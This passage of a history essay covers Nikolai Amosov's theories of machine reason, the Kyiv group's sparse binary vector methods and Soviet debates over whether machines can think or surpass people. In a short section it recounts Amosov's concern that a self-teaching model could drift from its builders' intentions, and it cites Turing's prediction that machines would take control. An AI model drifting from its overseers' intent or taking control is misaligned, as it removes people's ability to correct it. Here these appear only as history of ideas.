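Hyperdimensional computing now includes a family of methods for combining and comparing long vectors. Kleyko and colleagues list twelve, including the Kyiv group's, which they call Sparse Binary Distributed Representations. The best known, they say, is Holographic Reduced Representations, which Tony Plate developed in the early 1990s using vectors of real numbers. Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons, uses Plate's method. It can recognise handwritten digits, answer questions about a list of them and draw its answers with a simulated arm. The accounts of associative-projective networks describe no comparable demonstration.

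Rachkovskij was one of the surveys' two main authors, so the space they give to the Kyiv work is weak evidence of its importance. Better evidence comes from researchers elsewhere who built on it. In 2015 Mika Laiho and colleagues proposed sparse block codes, which divide a vector into blocks with a single 1 in each. Laiho's group kept the sparse binary vectors but wanted the vector for a whole not to resemble the vectors for its parts. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020) developed this approach further in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* and acknowledged both Laiho's work and Rachkovskij's.

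The 2025 Technion paper is the clearest recent case because it starts from thinning itself. It tests how well two versions of the procedure hold a target density of 2 percent, with 500 runs for each number of parts from two to ten. The version described above overshoots, ending between 2 and 3.8 percent. A subtractive version, which removes the 1s that also occur in the shuffled copies, ends between 1.65 and 2 percent but usually takes many more steps.

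The paper's own method begins with the fast version and finishes with the subtractive one. This keeps the density between 1.8 and 2.1 percent and takes at most five steps for four or more parts. The method also shuffles each part according to its position, so the result records their order, and includes a way to recover the parts. For vectors of length 2,000 that combine six parts, the calculated chance of mistaking a random vector for a part is about 2.7 in 10,000. Doubling the length reduces it to about 2 in 10 million. These results show that the method is sound, but they cover only random vectors, not images or sentences, so they don't establish what it is useful for.

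### Does the method descend from Amosov?

The Kyiv researchers Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and Revunova (2018) call their approach a development of the ideas of Amosov and his school in *Neural Distributed Representations of Vector Data in Intelligent Information Technologies*. In 2013, the centenary of Amosov's birth, Kasatkina, Kasatkin and colleagues published *The implementation of the ideas of Academician N. M. Amosov in neural information technologies*. *Neural Distributed Representations for Artificial Intelligence and Modeling of Thinking* (Rachkovskij, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2022) makes the claim less strongly, though its title echoes that of Amosov's 1965 book. Its co-authors include Denis Kleyko and Evgeny Osipov, from outside the Kyiv group.

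These papers come from Amosov's former colleagues and their successors, whose loyalty gave them reason to honour a famous founder. Their earlier bibliographies are more informative, because they were not written for an anniversary. Amosov features prominently in work on the whole mind but is almost absent from work on the method. The 2000 paper on models of the world cites seven works that he wrote or co-wrote, while the 2001 paper on thinning cites two: the English edition of the 1965 book and the collective monograph of 1991.

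The mathematics supports the same division. Thinning corrects a problem with distributed patterns that M-networks don't have, and nothing in an M-network corresponds to a permutation. The 2001 paper draws its technical background from Hebb's assemblies, the associative memories of David Willshaw, Günther Palm and John Hopfield, and Plate's and Pentti Kanerva's ways of encoding structure. A reader could understand every step of the procedure without having heard of Amosov, but it is much harder to explain without him why a group in Kyiv wanted a single format for sights, feelings, plans and actions.

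Researchers outside Kyiv credit the method but not Amosov. The Technion paper attributes thinning to Rachkovskij and Kussul and does not mention Amosov in its review of earlier methods. Kleyko and colleagues also do not name him when they trace the field's early ideas to work by Kanerva (1988), Eduardo Mizraji (1989), Paul Smolensky (1990), Rachkovskij and Fedoseyeva (1990), Plate (1991) and Kussul's group (1991).

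Kyiv was one of several places where the field began within about three years, and the field would very probably exist today even if Kussul had kept building robots instead. Its two usual names came later and from elsewhere. Ross Gayler introduced "vector symbolic architectures" in 2003, and Kanerva introduced "hyperdimensional computing" in 2009. Kanerva also independently proposed, in 1998, the simpler method that Rachkovskij and Fedoseyeva had used in 1990, which binds vectors by keeping only the 1s they share.

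## Amosov on machine reason, and the judgement of historians

Amosov expected far more from machines than his colleagues could achieve with robots and vectors. By the early 1970s he was predicting that models of human intelligence would surpass the original. He also had views on whether a machine could feel, want and create, but said much less about whether it might be dangerous.

### Feelings, will and creativity

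Amosov's 1965 theory already included nodes for feelings, which a computer could in principle run. His 1968 booklet likewise defined the rest of the mind in terms that did not require a living brain. He deliberately called consciousness a "programme", consisting of attention, a sense of time, the ability to tell real things from imagined ones, and the distinction between oneself and other people. He defined creativity as combining existing models in the cortex into new ones, either through a search or by chance.

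But Amosov did not expect a creative machine soon. The "artificial intellect" he wanted to build first would have neither will nor creativity. He mentioned an artificial intellect with the creative energy of people only as an example of a discovery too new for any model of society to predict.

Трахтенберг (2011), a memoir by Amosov's friend Isaak Trakhtenberg, attributes to Amosov the bolder view that artificial intelligence can reproduce a person's thoughts, conscious and subconscious mind, will and, finally, creativity. Trakhtenberg, a specialist in occupational medicine, does not date this view or quote Amosov's own words. Amosov may not have changed his mind, since in 1968 he had ruled out will and creativity only for the first version.

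Amosov's novel *Notes from the Future*, which a magazine serialised in 1965, is less helpful here. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Amosov, N*, its hero wakes from a deep freeze in 1991, is cured of leukaemia and reflects on a world where immortality has become possible. There are no thinking machines in the summary.

### Could a machine surpass people?

Amosov wrote in 1968 that specialists who joined their programs together could build a model "smarter" than all of them combined. He meant only that the model would reveal effects its makers had missed, because nobody can run such a complex system in their head. A weather model is smarter than its makers in this sense. But elsewhere in the booklet he defined "smarter" as having more models and more of the high floors, and by that definition a large enough machine would be smarter than a person.

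He also ranked complex systems by how freely they can change, and put machines at the end.

| System | Structure | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Rigid, made of complex molecules | Mutation |
| Organism with a cerebral cortex | Rigid, made of cells | Limited self-organisation, through links formed in the cortex |
| Human society | Flexible, made of people, models and things | Extensive self-organisation, through creativity and making things |
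| "Machines" (hypothetical) | Flexible without limit, made of artificial elements | Unlimited self-organisation and spread |

Amosov added that the system of machines might never come about. He was more confident in *Modeling of intelligence* (Amosov, 1974). There he believed it would be possible "in the nondistant future" to develop models with the same algorithmic structure as human intelligence, and that these would "ultimately" surpass it, though he set no date for this. The article is probably from 1972, because it appeared in the journal's volume 8 and volume 15 is from 1979.

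### Was Amosov worried?

Amosov came closest to a warning in a short passage about control in the 1968 booklet. Human thinking, he wrote, is limited and subjective, and it gets carried away. A model in the mind grows stronger with use, and if nothing corrects it, it can distort all the others. In a person this ends in mental illness, and societies are prone to something similar. Machines would also be limited and subjective, because every model simplifies, but Amosov hoped that they would at least not get carried away. He then doubted this too, because a complex model has to teach itself and so changes the programs it started with. He answered that people can regulate the learning, but he did not explain how.

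AI researchers worry about this problem today, since a system that learns may drift from what its builders intended. But Amosov gave it three sentences, and the harm he had in mind was poor management. At the time, computers only carried out people's wishes. He expected them to acquire their own direct links with nature, technology, people and even books, and he reported this without alarm. He also suggested calculating which form of society would work best and then rebuilding a real society to match. He wrote that the results needed caution because the data on people were so rough, but he hardly worried about machines becoming too capable.

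In 1974 Amosov named one consequence of artificial intelligence, that it could greatly accelerate science. His late forecasts were optimistic too. According to Trakhtenberg, Amosov admitted in a late book, *Reason, Man, Society, Future*, that many of his convictions had changed, and he concluded that humanity as a whole would not perish, although saving it would take hard work. Trakhtenberg does not say that Amosov's views on machines were among the changed convictions. The forecasts deal with matters such as health, war and globalisation, so they are not evidence that Amosov had examined the risks of machine reason and dismissed them, but it would be wrong to describe him as someone who warned about it.

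### The general algorithm of reason

Trakhtenberg credits Amosov with the idea of a "general algorithm of reason", which evolution has put to work in living systems from the cell to society. He adds that it "served as the basis" for creating artificial intelligence. As history this is wrong, because the field began in the United States in the 1950s without Amosov. As a summary of what Amosov hoped for, it makes sense, and the 1968 booklet contains most of the reasoning:

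1. All complex living systems process information in basically the same way.
2. The process does not depend on the material that carries it out.
3. Feelings, consciousness, will and creativity are parts of the process.
4. A machine that carried out the whole process would therefore have them too.
5. A machine can hold more models than a brain, so it could reason better than a person.

Amosov's evidence for a shared process was what he called the general "algorithm of cognition". A need creates an interest in something. If what the system perceives matches nothing in its memory, it searches for more information, first by adjusting its senses and then by acting on the object. Meanwhile, the most similar stored model becomes active and serves as a hypothesis. For example, a dog that hears a strange noise pricks up its ears, goes to look and half expects a cat. Amosov thought society does the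 same through science, and records its needs and interests in speeches, documents and books.

This description is too broad, because it fits almost anything that investigates its surroundings. A dog and an academy of sciences may both search when something puzzles them, but this does not show that they share one algorithm that an engineer could write down.

Amosov argued that the material a system is made of does not matter. He described life as a set of programs that run mainly on proteins, and argued that an artificial system could run the same programs of movement, growth and adaptation. But he also gave a good reason to doubt this. He wrote that a model of blood circulation can start with whole organs, whereas a model of cancer has to start with molecules, because that is where the disease arises. Nobody had shown that the mind resembles circulation in this respect. If thinking depends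 on details inside the nerve cells, a network of concepts will leave out something essential.

The science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov had made a different argument against mechanical thought in 1961. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), by the historian Olessia Kirtchik, retells his story "Game", in which 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to each other according to fixed rules. After a few hours they learn that they have translated a Portuguese phrase into Russian. None of them had realised this, so the organiser concludes that a computer does not think either. The philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, the Chinese room, in 1980.

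Amosov's theory suggests a reply. No node in his network understands a scene, just as no mathematician in the stadium understands Portuguese, but he thought the network as a whole could. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov made the general point in a 1961 public lecture, saying that a very large system of purely "arithmetical" elements can acquire new properties. The reply works quite well for understanding but is weaker for feelings, because a machine that runs away when a node called "fear" is active isn't necessarily afraid.

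Amosov expected to surpass human intelligence by first copying its structure, and Soviet chess programs were a small test of that approach. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent decades on a program based on how a master thinks, but never got it to play competitively. Mikhail Donskoy's group in Moscow ignored human thinking and used combinatorial methods to build Kaissa, which became a world champion among chess programs. Chess is only one game, but Kaissa showed that a machine can play it well without imitating human thought.

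### The Soviet dispute

Among Soviet specialists, Amosov's prediction was less daring than it might seem. The CIA's *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964) describes a conference in Moscow in June 1962 at which about 1,000 specialists discussed whether machines can think. Most agreed that machines could reproduce human intellectual functions, but they argued more about whether a machine could surpass people. The physiologist Pyotr Anokhin thought that a machine could solve only the problems people gave it, using methods people had put into it. Glushkov, Amosov's director, replied that some machines already set themselves smaller problems to solve a larger one. He held that a machine could be smarter than one person or even a group, but never than human society as a whole.

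Amosov's idea of a machine "smarter than its makers" stays within Glushkov's limit. His 1968 ranking goes beyond that limit, at least as a possibility, because it places machines above society in their capacity to change.

Kolmogorov thought that science could in principle model the mind, and that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would itself be a thinking being. In practice, though, he was "a big sceptic", in his own words, and considered existing machines nowhere near human creativity. Amosov agreed on the principle but was much more hopeful about the practice.

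The Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov rejected the question itself. In 1966 he and two co-authors wrote that Western engineers were stuck on the problem of "man and machine" because they had posed it badly. Ilyenkov held that thought comes from the shared activity of generations of people, so the real question was how people relate to each other through their machines. Amosov had a partial answer, because his model included other people's expected feelings and a sense of duty that comes from upbringing. But he represented society as nodes inside one person's mind. Ilyenkov would have objected that this starts with the individual when it should start with society. The model's construction supports that objection, because a builder who writes the nodes for duty by hand can include only what he already knows about society.

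In 1964, the CIA's analysts thought Kolmogorov's side was winning. Kirtchik, with hindsight, finds that a different view prevailed, that a computer can assist human thinking but does not think.

### What the state wanted from AI

Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general and specialist in automatic control, did most to establish AI in the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He ran its first AI council, founded in 1973, and an AI section founded a year later. Yet he told the academy in 1986 that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". He had written in 1985 that a chess tournament between computers is really a tournament between their programmers.

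This was less contradictory than it sounds. Pospelov wanted to use AI to manage factories, oil fields and eventually the national economy. Such a system had to use knowledge that nobody could state in exact formulas, but it did not need a mind. Dmitry Pospelov, a namesake and the field's intellectual leader, developed "situational management" for the same purpose. It described a seaport or a city in terms closer to ordinary language, with values such as "quite far" and "very close".

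The programme remained small. Germogen Pospelov counted 30 to 35 people capable of leading AI projects in 1975, and about 250 working in the field in 1986, when the United States probably had several thousand. In 1987 the academy's leadership made AI a high priority and recommended reopening departments of computational linguistics in several cities, including Kyiv. A Soviet association for AI followed in 1989, after Amosov had given up his department and two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

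### How historians treat Amosov

Kirtchik's history of Soviet AI from its origins to the late 1980s does not mention Amosov, partly because it follows the people who claimed the label "AI" at the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Research on learning from data and on imitating living things had other labels and a separate section there. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, later famous for their theory of statistical learning, did not belong to the AI bodies either. Amosov's location in Kyiv does not fully explain the omission, because Kirtchik discusses Glushkov, who also worked there. Amosov had also been writing about an "artificial intellect" since 1968 and co-authored two papers at the 1975 conference in Tbilisi, a conference that Kirtchik describes at some length.

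Kirtchik argues that Soviet researchers concentrated on control and coordination, and that even the enthusiasts for cybernetics seldom took a purely mechanical view of thought. Adding Amosov would complicate this account without overturning it. He modelled an individual mind and expected machines to surpass it, which goes well beyond treating them as tools. But he wanted models mainly to help people control complex systems, and he praised Glushkov's plan to run the economy with such a model. He also didn't think of reasoning as mere calculation. Dmitry Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin criticised American programs for choosing among options that somebody had listed in advance, and proposed a machine that would build its own model of its surroundings. Amosov's wolf, sheep and river reflect the same thinking.

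Gerovitch (2002), in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, treats Soviet cybernetics as a reform movement that had become a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s. The book has sections on the brain and on physiology, but no heading names Amosov. It would be unfair to apply this judgement of the movement to Kussul's circuits, which came later. It fits Amosov's plans for modelling whole societies better, because they relied on data that he admitted nobody had.

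Western observers at the time had little chance to judge him. The CIA report rated Soviet research as roughly equal to American work and noted a strong emphasis on modelling the brain, but it used material that predated Amosov's book. The Tbilisi conference drew 220 foreign scientists, more than a hundred of them American. One Soviet participant described the American papers as utilitarian and lacking in theory "but effective". Kirtchik similarly concludes that the Soviet programme stayed far more speculative than its American counterpart and had fewer industrial applications. Amosov's theory fits that description, but the cart in the park was a working machine, and neither Kirtchik's article nor the CIA report assesses it.

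### His reputation today

Praise for Amosov as a cybernetician comes mostly from Ukrainian institutions and from people who knew him. The centenary tribute *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* calls him the founder of Ukrainian biocybernetics. Akademperiodyka (2013), the academy's publishing house, credits him with founding a school of biological and medical cybernetics. The complete work it chose to reprint in its memorial volume, however, was *Thoughts and Heart*, the novel about surgery known in English as *The Open Heart*. Doctors wrote many of these tributes, which are good evidence that colleagues admired him but do not evaluate his theory or his robots.

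Boris Malinovsky, a chronicler of Soviet computing, is a partial exception. A 2012 collection he helped compile, listed in NAS of Ukraine's *Amosov Mykola Mykhaylovych*, places Amosov, a surgeon, in the distinguished company of Glushkov and Sergei Lebedev, who built the first Soviet electronic computer. But Malinovsky worked at the same institute, and the book gathers the three men's writings and their contemporaries' memories, so it is closer to a tribute than to an independent assessment.

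Amosov is a national figure among the Ukrainian public. Світогляд (2013), a Ukrainian popular-science magazine, reported that a poll on outstanding Ukrainians had put him at the top alongside Yaroslav the Wise, the eleventh-century ruler of Kyiv. Probably few people voted for him because of his work on M-networks, since he was famous for heart operations and for books on health, including an account of trying to reverse his own ageing through exercise. But the academy's prize in his name covers artificial intelligence, which keeps his work in that field in view among specialists in Ukraine.

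Researchers elsewhere can arrive at similar ideas without him. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026) proposes an artificial mind in which competing needs determine what an agent does and emotions signal whether a need has been met. This is close to what Amosov published in 1965. The introduction traces attempts to model the psyche back to the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, and the account of the concept draws on Anokhin and Freud, but neither passage names Amosov. Kolonin works in Novosibirsk, so a language barrier is unlikely to explain the omission.

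English-language writers on the risks of AI also seem largely unaware of Amosov, although his main book, his novel and the 1974 article all appeared in English. He came too late to be a pioneer of the subject. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control, Wiener discussed the ethics of machines that learn in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), and I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
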